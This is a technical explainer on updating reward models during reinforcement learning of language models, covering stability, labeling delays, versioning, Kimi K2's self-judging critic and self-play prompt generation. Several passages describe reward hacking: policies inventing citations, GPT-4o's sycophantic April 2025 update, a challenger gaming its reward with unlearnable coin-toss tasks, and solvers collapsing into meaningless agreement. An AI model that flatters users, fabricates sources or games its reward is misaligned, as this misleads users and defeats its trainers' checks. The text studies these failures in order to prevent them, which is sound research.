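A changing reward can destabilize the policy. Researchers have documented this problem, but the claim that it explains industry practice is an inference. Asghari and colleagues' interleaved training got sharply worse late in the run until they added the affirmative nudge. Shafayat and colleagues found self-training much more stable when they generated the labels once and kept them fixed.

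Part of the difficulty of updating the reward model during a run depends on the algorithm. PPO's value model predicts how much reward the policy will get, and PPO reinforces responses that beat the prediction. Suppose an update to the reward model raises every score by 1. Until the value model catches up, every response looks better than expected, including the bad ones. The extra reinforcement cancels out on average, but it makes each policy update noisier. GRPO avoids this problem by comparing each response with others that the same reward model has just scored.

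Neither algorithm protects against a reward model update that changes which response scores higher. The policy then has to unlearn behavior that was recently rewarded. This is intended when the update corrects an error, but if the reward model is fitting a few noisy labels, successive updates may push the policy back and forth.

Developers can limit this by updating the reward model on a schedule and keeping it frozen between updates. This lets them check each new version before using it and gives the policy time to adapt. However, the policy keeps training on any remaining errors in the reward model until the next update, as in Wolf and colleagues' runs without restarts.

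*Rubric Curriculum RL* shows that a reward can change on a schedule while the judge stays fixed. Training starts with one criterion from a rubric and adds another after a set number of steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With three active criteria, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Adding a fourth changes them to 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. Although half of the reward then depends on the new criterion, the developers know exactly what changed and when.

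### Slow labels and extra hardware

Human labels take time to collect, so the InternLM2 developers had to use preferences gathered before each round began. With interleaved updating, the policy would have to wait for labels after every batch. Suppose a run needs 20,000 comparisons, about as many as Asghari and colleagues' method needed, in batches of 64. If 64 people were always ready and each comparison took two minutes, labeling would add about ten hours of waiting. A large developer could manage this, though keeping 64 people on call throughout training would be awkward.

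Longer tasks make the delay much worse. In the search stage of Chang and colleagues' recipe, a single attempt can be 30,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long. If a labeler needed an hour to compare two such attempts, the same 20,000 labels would add about thirteen days.

Developers can avoid the wait for labels by continuing to train the policy while people label its earlier responses. The reward model is then trained on responses from a slightly outdated policy, so corrections arrive late. Automated labels remove the delay, but they contain the errors of whatever produces them, and answer keys exist only for some tasks.

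A reward model that trains during the run also needs more memory. With common settings, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's records, while scoring takes about 2. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model like Skywork's would therefore need roughly 128 GB instead of 16 GB, before counting temporary storage. The 106-billion-parameter policy needs about 1,700 GB by the same estimate, so the extra 112 GB would add less than 7% to that.

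Memory is therefore a weak reason to freeze a small reward model when the policy is large, but a stronger reason when the two models are the same size, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiments. Developers can save memory by updating only the reward model's last layers, as R2M does, but this also limits what the reward model can learn. Self-reward can remove the need for a second model, but the judge is then more likely to share the policy's errors.

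### Scores from different versions

Updating the reward model makes its scores harder to compare over time. A refitted reward model could add 5 to every score without changing any of its predictions, since only the differences matter. Chang and colleagues point out a related problem when comparing datasets. They used the same reward model to score the responses that people had chosen and rejected in three datasets:

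| Dataset | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The rejected responses in the first dataset score far above the chosen ones in the third, but they aren't necessarily better, because Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point that holds across datasets. Scores from one fixed model can be this hard to compare across prompts, so comparing scores from different versions of a model requires even more care.

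Keeping the reward model fixed lets developers use the reward to track the policy's progress. Every five steps, Chang and colleagues averaged the Skywork reward on a fixed set of Arena-Hard prompts. A rise in that average had to come from the policy's responses. If they had updated the reward model halfway through, the rise could have come from a change in either model.

Developers can correct for this by saving a set of responses and scoring them again with every version of the reward model. Suppose the policy's average score rises from 2.0 to 3.0 after an update, while the saved responses' average rises from 0.5 to 1.2. The policy was 1.5 points ahead of the saved responses and is now 1.8 ahead, so the real improvement is closer to 0.3 than to 1.0. If the new version also spreads its scores more widely, developers also need to rescale the difference. The extra scoring takes little compute,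 but the correction gets less reliable as training continues because the policy's responses become less like the saved ones.

A fixed reward model makes the reward curve easier to read, but the curve can still be misleading. When Hong and colleagues kept VerifyRM fixed, the reward it gave rose to nearly 1 as the policy's accuracy collapsed. Chang and colleagues needed a separate judge to show that their policy had improved.

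### Training a second policy

A reward model is also more valuable if developers can reuse it to train a larger policy, try another algorithm, or repeat a failed run. Chang and colleagues, for example, took another group's reward model and used it on a policy that the group had never seen.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model trained alongside one policy can train another. They alternated between training the policy and training the reward model, much as Christiano and colleagues had done. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new, randomly initialized policy. They used the task's true reward both to label the reward model's training data and to evaluate the two policies.

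The main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The first policy trained for a total of between 1 million and 8 million time steps, depending on how long it trained between rounds of data collection. The number of comparisons stayed the same. Each setting had ten reward models, each used to train five new policies. Training the first policy for longer made it better but made the new policies worse.

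The preference data may explain why. After 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed the robot running well. The reward model had learned to tell good running from slightly better running, but it had been trained on few examples of a robot going from poor movement to good movement. A policy starting from scratch has to make that transition, which the first policy had already made. In the run with 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range more evenly. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they found no significant effect of longer training in their simpler tasks.

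One of those simpler tasks had two rooms connected by a doorway, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy spent most of its time there, so the reward model learned little about the outer room and sometimes gave it very high scores by mistake. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the first, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first. The first policy's performance hardly changed, so watching it would not have revealed the problem.

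The same thing could happen with a language model. Suppose a policy invents citations early in an interleaved run, and new labels teach the reward model to reject them. The policy stops inventing citations, so thousands of later labels contain none, and the reward model may gradually lose what it learned about them. Nobody would notice during the run, but a new policy that invents citations could then get high scores for it. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data should help, but each update then has to process more data.

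Experiments with language models are more reassuring so far. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, Mutual-Taught and SAVE, the updated reward models all worked well on fresh policies. However, those policies could already write competent responses, while McKinney and colleagues' new policies started from random behaviour.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to repair a faulty reward function while a policy trains. In three simulated tasks (traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response), new policies trained on the repaired rewards performed nearly optimally. But in the glucose task, performance fell when the new policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair.

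Developers can test the final reward model directly by freezing it, training a new policy with it, and having people or an independent judge evaluate that policy. This requires an extra training run. Developers who plan to discard the reward model can skip the test, since they need only the policy they have already trained.

### Tests, faults and the GPT-4o update

If the reward model changes during a run, developers end up with a version they didn't test beforehand. This concern is mostly an inference and is easy to exaggerate, because tests before a run can miss later failures even when the reward model is frozen, as happened with VerifyRM. But if something goes wrong, developers can test the frozen model again, which makes the fault easier to trace.

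OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows how a change in the reward can get past normal testing. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

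Suppose the main reward model scores an honest response 1.2 and a flattering one 0.8, while users score them 0.3 and 0.9. If the user score counts half as much as the main reward, the totals are 1.35 and 1.25, so training favours the honest response. If both count equally, the totals are 1.5 and 1.7, and training favours the flattering one. Adding a new signal can therefore reverse a preference even when the main reward model doesn't change.

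OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results. It completed the release on April 25, changed ChatGPT's instructions on April 27 to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous model on April 28. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

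This was a change in the mix of rewards, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe a reward model that kept learning during the run, so the case isn't evidence that online reward model training caused the failure. It does show that recent feedback from real people can make a reward worse, and that faults can be hard to trace. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, and a week after the release OpenAI could give only an early assessment of what each had contributed. Tracing a fault could be harder still in an interleaved run, which might change the reward thousands of times.

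Developers can make such a run easier to investigate by saving numbered versions of the reward model, along with the labels behind each update. Saving an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 16 GB. With 200,000 labels in batches of 64, keeping every version would take about 50 TB, and keeping one in every hundred would take about 0.5 TB. Restoring the exact state of training takes more space, because developers must also save the optimizer's state.

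Developers can also test each new version of the reward model on a fixed evaluation set before it replaces the old one. The new version has to score known examples correctly, including flattering answers and invented citations. This takes time and catches only the faults that someone thought to include. If developers keep using the same examples to choose between versions, they will start to favour versions that happen to do well on that set, so they need to replace some examples and keep others out of the selection process.

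Rolling back the reward model doesn't undo what the policy has learned. If the reward model starts to reward flattery at batch 1,000 and developers notice at batch 1,500, restoring the version from batch 900 leaves them with a policy that already flatters. They can try to train the behaviour away, or restore the policy from batch 900 as well and lose 600 batches of training. A policy can also learn to exploit a fixed reward model, but then developers only have to roll back the policy.

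### Kimi K2's changing critic

The clearest industry counterexample is Kimi K2, a model with about one trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model judges its own responses on tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot keeps training the model as a judge during reinforcement learning.

Moonshot first trained the model to judge responses during supervised fine-tuning, using public and internal preference data. During reinforcement learning, the model serves as both actor and critic. The actor writes several responses to a prompt, and the critic compares them in pairs and ranks them using three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics describe the general values Moonshot wants the assistant to have, prescriptive rubrics target reward hacking, and human-written rubrics cover particular kinds of request. Some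 criteria are mandatory, and the critic can weigh the others against its own judgment.

The corrections come from mathematics, logic and programming problems with verifiable rewards, which Kimi K2 also trains on. Moonshot uses the model's responses to these problems to continuously update the critic. For example, if the policy writes two programs and only one passes the tests, the critic can learn to prefer the one that passes. The report's description of the method doesn't specify the loss or how often the updates happen. According to Moonshot's summary on the Kimi website, the aim is to keep the critic accurate on the latest policy's responses.

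The policy's update also reduces some of the problems of a moving target. Kimi K2 minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $K$ is the number of responses to the prompt, $\bar r(x)$ is their average reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the previous policy, and $\tau$ controls how far the policy moves. The loss pushes the policy to make response $y_i$ about $e^{(r-\bar r)/\tau}$ times as likely as before. With $\tau = 1$, a response that scores 0.5 above average becomes about 1.65 times as likely. If an update to the critic raised all the scores for a prompt equally, the average would rise too, and the policy's update would stay the same. Because $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ moves with the policy, the formula limits each step but not the total distance, like Asghari and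 colleagues' moving anchor.

This design avoids several of the practical problems. Answer keys and program tests provide labels immediately, so training doesn't wait for people. The labels also come from outside the model, so the critic isn't learning only from its own judgments. Moonshot claims that skill at judging mathematics and code carries over to tasks without a verifiable answer. This is plausible for abilities that the tasks share, such as noticing a contradiction, but program tests can't train a critic to recognize when an essay flatters its reader.

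The same limit would apply to invented citations. For factual claims, Moonshot also used a separate judge trained to detect sentences that the material in the prompt doesn't support. This judge could detect a citation that doesn't appear in a supplied document, but it would be less useful when the prompt contains no sources and the model cites from memory.

Kimi K2 is good evidence that a critic can keep learning during a very large training run without making the run unworkable, but much weaker evidence that updating the critic improved the policy. The report's section on the critic describes broad improvements from the method but doesn't compare it with a run that used a frozen critic. High scores on programming benchmarks don't show whether the updates helped either, because the policy trained on programming with verifiable rewards.

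DeepSeek may have adopted a similar design. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a blog post summarizing how DeepSeek built its V4 model, the policy judges its own responses on hard-to-verify tasks, and training improves its writing and judging together. If this summary is right, the judge changes throughout the run, as in Kimi K2. The post does not establish that verifiable tasks correct the judge in the same way, and it does not compare the design with a fixed judge.

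These designs suit developers who already train on many verifiable tasks, since those tasks provide labels for the critic with almost no extra work. Developers whose tasks all need human judgment would still have to wait for labels, so updating the reward model between runs may remain more practical for them.

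## How could online reward training be combined with prompts generated during training?

The methods so far change the policy, the judge or both, but most of them use a fixed set of prompts. These prompts eventually stop being useful, because once all of the policy's responses to a prompt are about equally good, it learns almost nothing from comparing them. Developers can generate new prompts during training to keep the policy learning, but these may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

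Yuan and colleagues generated prompts for their self-rewarding models without considering which ones the current policy could learn most from. The eva method, which Ye and colleagues developed in 2024 and 2025, uses the reward model's scores to identify those prompts.

### How eva chooses and rewrites prompts

In eva, a creator writes prompts and a solver answers them. The solver is the policy. The creator looks for prompts with high regret, meaning that the best possible policy would get a much higher reward than the current one does. Nobody knows how the best possible policy would respond, so eva estimates regret from the policy's own responses. With six responses $y_1,\dots,y_6$ to prompt $x$, the informativeness of the prompt is

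$$\text{info}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i)$$

where $r$ is the reward score. A large gap suggests that the policy can write a good response but doesn't do so reliably. If the prompt is so easy that all six responses are good, or so hard that all six are bad, the gap is small.

One round with DPO works as follows:

1. The policy writes six responses to each of 10,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. ArmoRM, a fixed reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores them.
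2. The creator samples a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to their gaps.
3. A language model rewrites each selected prompt four times. Some rewrites add constraints or reasoning steps, and others move to a new topic.
4. The new training set takes 80% of its prompts from the rewrites and 20% from the originals.
5. The policy writes six responses to each prompt in the new set, and DPO trains it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

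Suppose six responses to the ice question score between 0.2 and 1.2, while six responses to "What is the capital of France?" score between 1.4 and 1.5. The gaps are 1.0 and 0.1, so the creator is about ten times as likely to pick the ice question. The creator might then rewrite that question as "Explain why ice floats on water but sinks in pure alcohol, and cite two studies."

### What eva gained

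Ye and colleagues started with Gemma-2-9B-it, which scored 41.3% on Arena-Hard. One round of DPO on human-written prompts raised this to 51.6%. They then compared several choices of prompts for a second round:

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| New human prompts | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Rewrites of uniformly chosen prompts | 57.5% | 53.4% |
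| Prompts sampled by gap, not rewritten | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| eva | 60.1% | 55.4% |

The rise from 51.6% to 60.1% includes the effect of a second round of training, and new human prompts produced almost the same gain. So eva can replace a second batch of human prompts, which is useful when developers have run out of them. Choosing prompts by their gaps added 2.6 points over choosing them uniformly, only slightly more than the margin of error of about two points on an Arena-Hard score.

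The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 51.7% to 55.5%, but the gain was only 0.3 points after adjusting for length, so longer responses probably account for most of the increase. The Arena-Hard scores in the table are not adjusted for length, and eva's responses on that benchmark were about 13% longer than those of the policy trained for one round. But length is unlikely to explain the whole Arena-Hard gain. The rewritten prompts were also harder and included more mathematics and coding, which may have prepared the policy for Arena-Hard's difficult requests. Accuracy on the GSM8K math test did not improve.

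The advantage of eva over human prompts depended on the number of human prompts. With 20,000 prompts per round, a second round on new human prompts lowered the Arena-Hard score from 53.2% to 47.0%, while eva raised it to 59.5%. With 60,000 prompts in the first round, DPO alone reached 58.9%, and the first round of eva added only 0.7 points. A second round of eva brought the score to 61.9%. The drop to 47.0% is hard to reconcile with the large gain from new human prompts in the smaller experiment, and Ye and colleagues did not tune these runs extensively.

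They also tested eva with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. Here the creator rewrites prompts after every small batch instead of between rounds, and informativeness is the highest score minus the average. With 10,000 prompts in total, RLOO reached 52.6% on Arena-Hard with human prompts and 57.3% with eva. The AlpacaEval scores were much closer, at 54.2% and 55.0%. With 30,000 prompts, all originals or rewrites of the same 10,000, eva reached 62.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 62.7% for training on 60,000 human prompts.

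### When a large gap is only noise

The reward model stayed fixed in all of these experiments. Ye and colleagues argue that it will eventually need continual training, because eva can generate prompts outside the range the reward model learned to score. They also suggest that this mismatch is one reason the gains shrink in later rounds. A KL penalty on the policy does not prevent the mismatch, because it limits changes in the policy's responses to a given prompt, not which prompts the creator writes.

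The selection rule makes this problem worse. Suppose six responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model adds a normally distributed random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is then about $2.5\sigma$. The creator treats this gap as a sign that the policy has something to learn.

Compare two kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Spread of true quality | Spread of scoring errors | Expected gap |
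|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the reward model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Unfamiliar to the reward model | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The spreads are standard deviations. For the familiar prompt, they combine to $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.45$, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a gap of about 1.1. The creator is almost twice as likely to select the unfamiliar prompt, even though the policy could learn only from the familiar one. If a tenth of the prompts are unfamiliar, they make up about a sixth of those selected. Rewriting them produces more prompts that the reward model scores inaccurately, and DPO then trains the policy on randomly labeled pairs.

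Random labels mostly waste training, but systematic errors can reinforce bad behavior in the policy. The rewritten ice question asks for two studies. If the policy can't recall any, it may invent them in some responses and say it has no sources in others. A reward model that overrates invented citations would give these responses very different scores. The creator would then select and rewrite the prompt, giving the policy more practice at inventing citations.

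Ye and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap came from scoring errors, but one of their comparisons suggests that large gaps may be unreliable. When they sampled prompts in proportion to the variance of the six scores, the Arena-Hard result was only 54.8%, below uniform selection. The standard deviation of six numbers is always between roughly 0.3 and 0.5 times the gap, so the two measures should favour many of the same prompts. But variance grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a prompt with four times the gap gets roughly sixteen times the weight, which concentrates training on the most extreme cases. If scoring errors produced many of those cases, this would explain the poor result. However, Ye and colleagues report only a weak correlation between variance and the gap, and their explanation is that the gap better matches what DPO learns from.

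A task creator can also exploit its reward even when the checks are accurate. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a challenger that gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds with a certain probability. If the challenger can write tasks that always have this success rate, it can get that reward whatever the solver does. For example, if the ideal rate is 50%, it could ask the solver to guess the result of a coin toss. The solver could never improve at this task, so the challenger would keep getting the highest reward for a task that teaches the solver nothing.

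### Rewarding a challenger for low scores

eva's creator does not itself learn, because a fixed procedure selects the prompts and a language model rewrites them. Other methods train the model that writes the prompts. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes them in common terms, with a challenger and a solver that each have their own reward.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as both the challenger, which writes prompts, and the solver, which answers them. The model writes a prompt when it receives a special instruction and otherwise answers prompts. The solver's reward is the reward model's score for each response. The challenger's reward is the negative of the average score across the responses to its prompt, so it learns to write prompts that the solver answers badly.

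This reduces the noise problem, because random errors partly cancel in an average, whereas they widen a gap. But unlike eva, it can reward the wrong prompts. Reward scores have no common zero point across prompts, as Chang and colleagues' comparison of three datasets showed, so a challenger can get a higher reward by switching to a type of prompt that always gets low scores, even if it isn't any harder. The challenger can also generate impossible requests. After 1,000 iterations, one of its prompts was a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank. In eva, six equally poor answers to such a request would produce a small gap.

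In some runs, the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With an older reward model from OpenAssistant, the solver learned to answer most prompts in Python, even when the prompts didn't call for code. The researchers therefore added a second reward, a grade from the original model, which stays frozen and scores each exchange on seven points covering both the prompt and the response. The challenger and the solver both receive this grade, so the challenger no longer benefits from nonsense. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

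The final experiments used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. GPT-4o compared each trained policy's responses on AlpacaEval with those of the original model:

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| GRPO on prompts from the Alpaca dataset | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality grade | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality grade | 40.6% |
| GRPO, then self-play without the quality grade | 40.0% |
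| GRPO, then self-play with the quality grade | 43.1% |

Because the comparison allows ties, the original model would win against itself only about a third of the time, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. Self-play without any training prompts did about as well as GRPO with them. The further rise from 40.9% to 43.1% is less certain, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The extra self-play also made the policy worse on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests, possibly because the generated prompts were too orderly.

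Both judges stayed fixed. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward model limits how far the policy can improve. With the OpenAssistant reward model, rewards rose during development but AlpacaEval scores did not. Switching to a better reward model solved the problem for these runs, but the new model received no labels on the prompts the challenger had invented.

### Filtering generated tasks

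Developers can also reject bad prompts before the policy trains on them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of this filtering with the effect of reward quality. A proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and a solver predicts the output. Both roles use Qwen3-4B-Base with different instructions. The filter runs each program twice and admits it to the training pool only if it works and prints the same output both times.

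The solver's reward is either grounded or intrinsic. A grounded reward depends on whether the prediction matches the program's real output. An intrinsic reward is the share of the solver's sixteen predictions that agree with the one being scored, so it can be high even when all of them are wrong. The proposer's reward is higher when the solver does badly, and it also has grounded and intrinsic versions. The researchers repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language they designed so that every valid program outputs exactly one integer.

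| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Off | Grounded | 0.002 to 0.006 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Off | Intrinsic | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.18 to 0.38 |

The ranges cover both versions of the proposer's reward. In Python, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed. A grounded reward did not prevent collapse in the unfiltered runs because the proposer started writing programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays decimals, so there was no single right answer to predict. The simple language rules out such programs, and there the grounded reward prevented collapse even without the filter.

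In Python, with the intrinsic reward and no filter, the solver's predictions agreed almost perfectly within about 200 steps, while its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Agreement was easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, so they did not get low rewards and drop out of training.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more for stability than the choice of reward. Their experiments support this for the tasks they tested, but a filter is not always enough. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, rewarding agreement led to a collapse even though the competition problems all had definite answers. Pu and colleagues' filtered runs may have avoided collapse because the tasks were easier or the pool kept changing.

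The filtered run with intrinsic rewards also relied on outside information. The filter executes every program to identify which tasks have a definite answer, though the solver never sees the answer. Open-ended prompts have no equivalent check. A language model could reject the submarine request as impossible, but it might accept a question based on a false medical claim that it treats as true.

In Python without the filter, the intrinsic solver surprisingly collapsed faster when its proposer's reward had access to the true outputs. Pu and colleagues think that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's predictions to agree. The finding may not be general, since in the simple language the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38, above the 0.18 of the run with the intrinsic proposer.

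The researchers also let a fraction of the failed programs through the filter. With a 5% leak, the gap between the intrinsic reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but held-out accuracy barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but only 0.004 with a 40% leak. Even at 40%, the average over a broader set of tests stayed near its starting value, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse. Checking even a few training rewards against real outcomes could reveal the problem much earlier.

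These measurements may vary between runs. When Pu and colleagues introduced the 5% leak after 150 steps with a strict filter, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. Oddly, the late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the start.

Strict filtering also left the solver with few new tasks. Late in the run, less than 1% of the proposer's output entered the pool, and learning stalled once the solver had used up the stored tasks. Loosening the filter did not help. The researchers suggest adding tasks from outside the loop instead.

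### Updating the judge without new labels

*J-Zero* combines generated prompts with a reward model that keeps learning. In each iteration, the challenger first learns to write prompts on which the solver scores poorly. The solver then trains on the prompts whose scores vary most, and finally the judge, which is the reward model, trains on new preference pairs. The judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2 and stays frozen while the other two models train.

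No one labels the pairs, and the judge's scores don't determine which response wins. The procedure assumes the order from how it produced the responses:

- The solver's answer beats the challenger's answer to the same prompt, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from smaller parts beats the solver's direct answer. The challenger splits the task into subtasks, the solver completes each one, and the challenger combines the results.

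The first rule is not fully independent of the judge, because the solver learned from the judge's scores. If the judge overrates invented citations, the solver will probably use more of them than the challenger, and labeling the solver's answer as better then reinforces the error. Mutual-Taught's assumption that newer responses are better can have the same effect. The second rule adds a new signal, because the extra work on each part can produce a better answer than the solver would write directly. But it could also teach the judge to prefer long answers, since combining several partial answers tends to produce more text.

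J-Zero outperformed comparable methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with verifiable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. It kept improving for at least ten iterations, while the other methods got worse after two. This comparison somewhat favours J-Zero, because its judge was trained on preference data before the "zero data" training began. Comparing J-Zero with a version that has a frozen judge is more informative, because both start with that advantage. The version with the updated judge still performed better overall. This is the best evidence so far that updating the reward model helps when the prompts are changing, but it does not show whether the constructed labels can correct an error that the judge and the solver share.

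### Changing the rubric while the judge stays fixed

*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompts and the judge's weights fixed, but the judge's criteria change along with the policy. The policy, the judge and the model that writes the criteria all start as copies of the same language model, and only the policy is trained.

Each time the policy returns to a prompt, the procedure updates that prompt's rubric:

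1. The policy writes eight responses. The judge estimates the probability that each response meets each criterion, and the weighted average becomes a provisional score.
2. The procedure picks three responses whose scores are well separated and stores them as examples of good, normal and bad responses.
3. At regular intervals, the rubric writer compares the stored examples and proposes new criteria that might explain the differences.
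4. Each criterion gets a utility, which is the variance of its scores across the stored examples multiplied by how well it ranks them in the order good, normal, bad. Criteria that stay near the bottom for three rounds in a row disappear.
5. The judge's scores on the remaining criteria, weighted by utility, become the rewards for GRPO.

A criterion that every response meets has no variance, so the method drops it from the rubric. This keeps the reward informative as the policy improves. But the previous rubric determines the order of the stored examples. Suppose that rubric gives higher scores to responses with citations, and the policy invents them. The "good" examples then contain invented citations and the "bad" ones contain none. A new criterion such as "Does not invent sources" would rank these examples in the opposite order, get a utility of zero, and eventually disappear. The method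 can refine a rubric that is roughly right, but it has trouble reversing the rubric's mistakes.

With Qwen3-4B as the starting model, the results on 500 HealthBench prompts were:

| Version | HealthBench score | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.3 | 1.00 |
| Full SERPO | 49.8 | 1.38 |
| Rubric stays fixed | 43.5 | 2.29 |
| Judge also trains | 43.2 | 1.76 |
| Rubric writer also trains | 43.8 | 1.94 |

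The lengths are averages over HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. About two-thirds of the gain remained when the rubric stayed fixed, and changing it added another six points while keeping responses shorter. Training the judge as well removed that extra gain. Wang and colleagues take this as support for keeping the judge fixed, so that the changing criteria have a stable reference. None of these versions received outside labels during training, so the result is a reason for caution about letting a judge learn from its own loop, but it does not show what would happen if the judge learned from people.

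GPT-5.1 graded the final responses with the official physician-written rubrics, which SERPO did not use, so the gains are more credible than a rise in the policy's own reward would be. However, the policy had trained on the same prompts, and its gains on the other two medical benchmarks were much smaller, at 0.9 and 2.7 points. Training with a stronger outside judge and the official rubrics raised the HealthBench score to 56.1, six points higher than with SERPO, so better information about quality still improved the results.

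### A combined loop

The following proposed loop combines parts of these methods. It uses generated prompts to find what the policy can still learn, and outside labels to find where the reward model is wrong.

1. **Generate prompts.** The creator rewrites prompts on which the policy's recent responses differed in quality. A filter removes impossible, contradictory and repetitive ones, and every batch keeps a share of prompts from real users.
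2. **Sample responses.** The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of reward models scores them.
3. **Label the uncertain cases.** People compare the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most. An answer key or a program's tests replace them where possible. People also label some randomly chosen pairs, because an ensemble can be confidently wrong.
4. **Update the reward model.** It trains on the new labels together with earlier ones.
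5. **Rescore.** The updated reward model scores all the responses again, including those that nobody labeled.
6. **Train the policy.** The policy learns from the new scores. The creator also uses them to choose which prompts to rewrite next.

Rescoring can separate the two kinds of gap in the earlier example. The unfamiliar prompt had an expected gap of 2.0, all of it from scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.8. If labels on similar prompts reduce that standard deviation to 0.2, the expected gap falls to 0.5. The familiar prompt still has a gap of 1.1 because its responses really differ, so the creator now selects it. With the old scores, the creator would keep rewriting the unfamiliar prompt.

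The same benefit would apply to the rewritten ice question if the labelers checked the citations in the responses. They would prefer the response that states it has no sources to the one that cites two invented studies. After enough such labels, the updated reward model would score the first response higher before the policy trained on either.

Researchers have tested several parts of the loop together, but none of these studies covers all of it:

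| Study | New prompts during training | Changes to the reward | Outside information during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | No | Reward model, after every batch | Simulated human choices on uncertain pairs |
| eva | Yes | None | None on the quality of responses |
| Language Self-Play | Yes | None | None |
| *J-Zero* | Yes | Judge, once per iteration | None |
| SERPO | No | Criteria only | None |
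| *Survive or Collapse* | Yes | None | Results of running programs |

In the table, "outside information" excludes anything a fixed reward model learned before the run. *J-Zero* is closest to the proposal, but it uses constructed labels instead of steps 3 and 4. Asghari and colleagues tested a similar version of steps 2 to 6, but with a simulator instead of people and prompts from a fixed collection.

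The missing combination is generated prompts with fresh human labels, and it could require more labeling work than either part suggests. Asghari and colleagues' method needed few labels partly because the reward model could apply what it learned to later prompts from the same collection. A creator keeps moving to new kinds of prompts, so the reward model may stay uncertain and keep needing labels. The prompts also get harder, and a labeler may need several minutes to check two citations or a long proof. Developers could limit this work by letting the creator introduce new kinds of prompts only as fast as people can label them.
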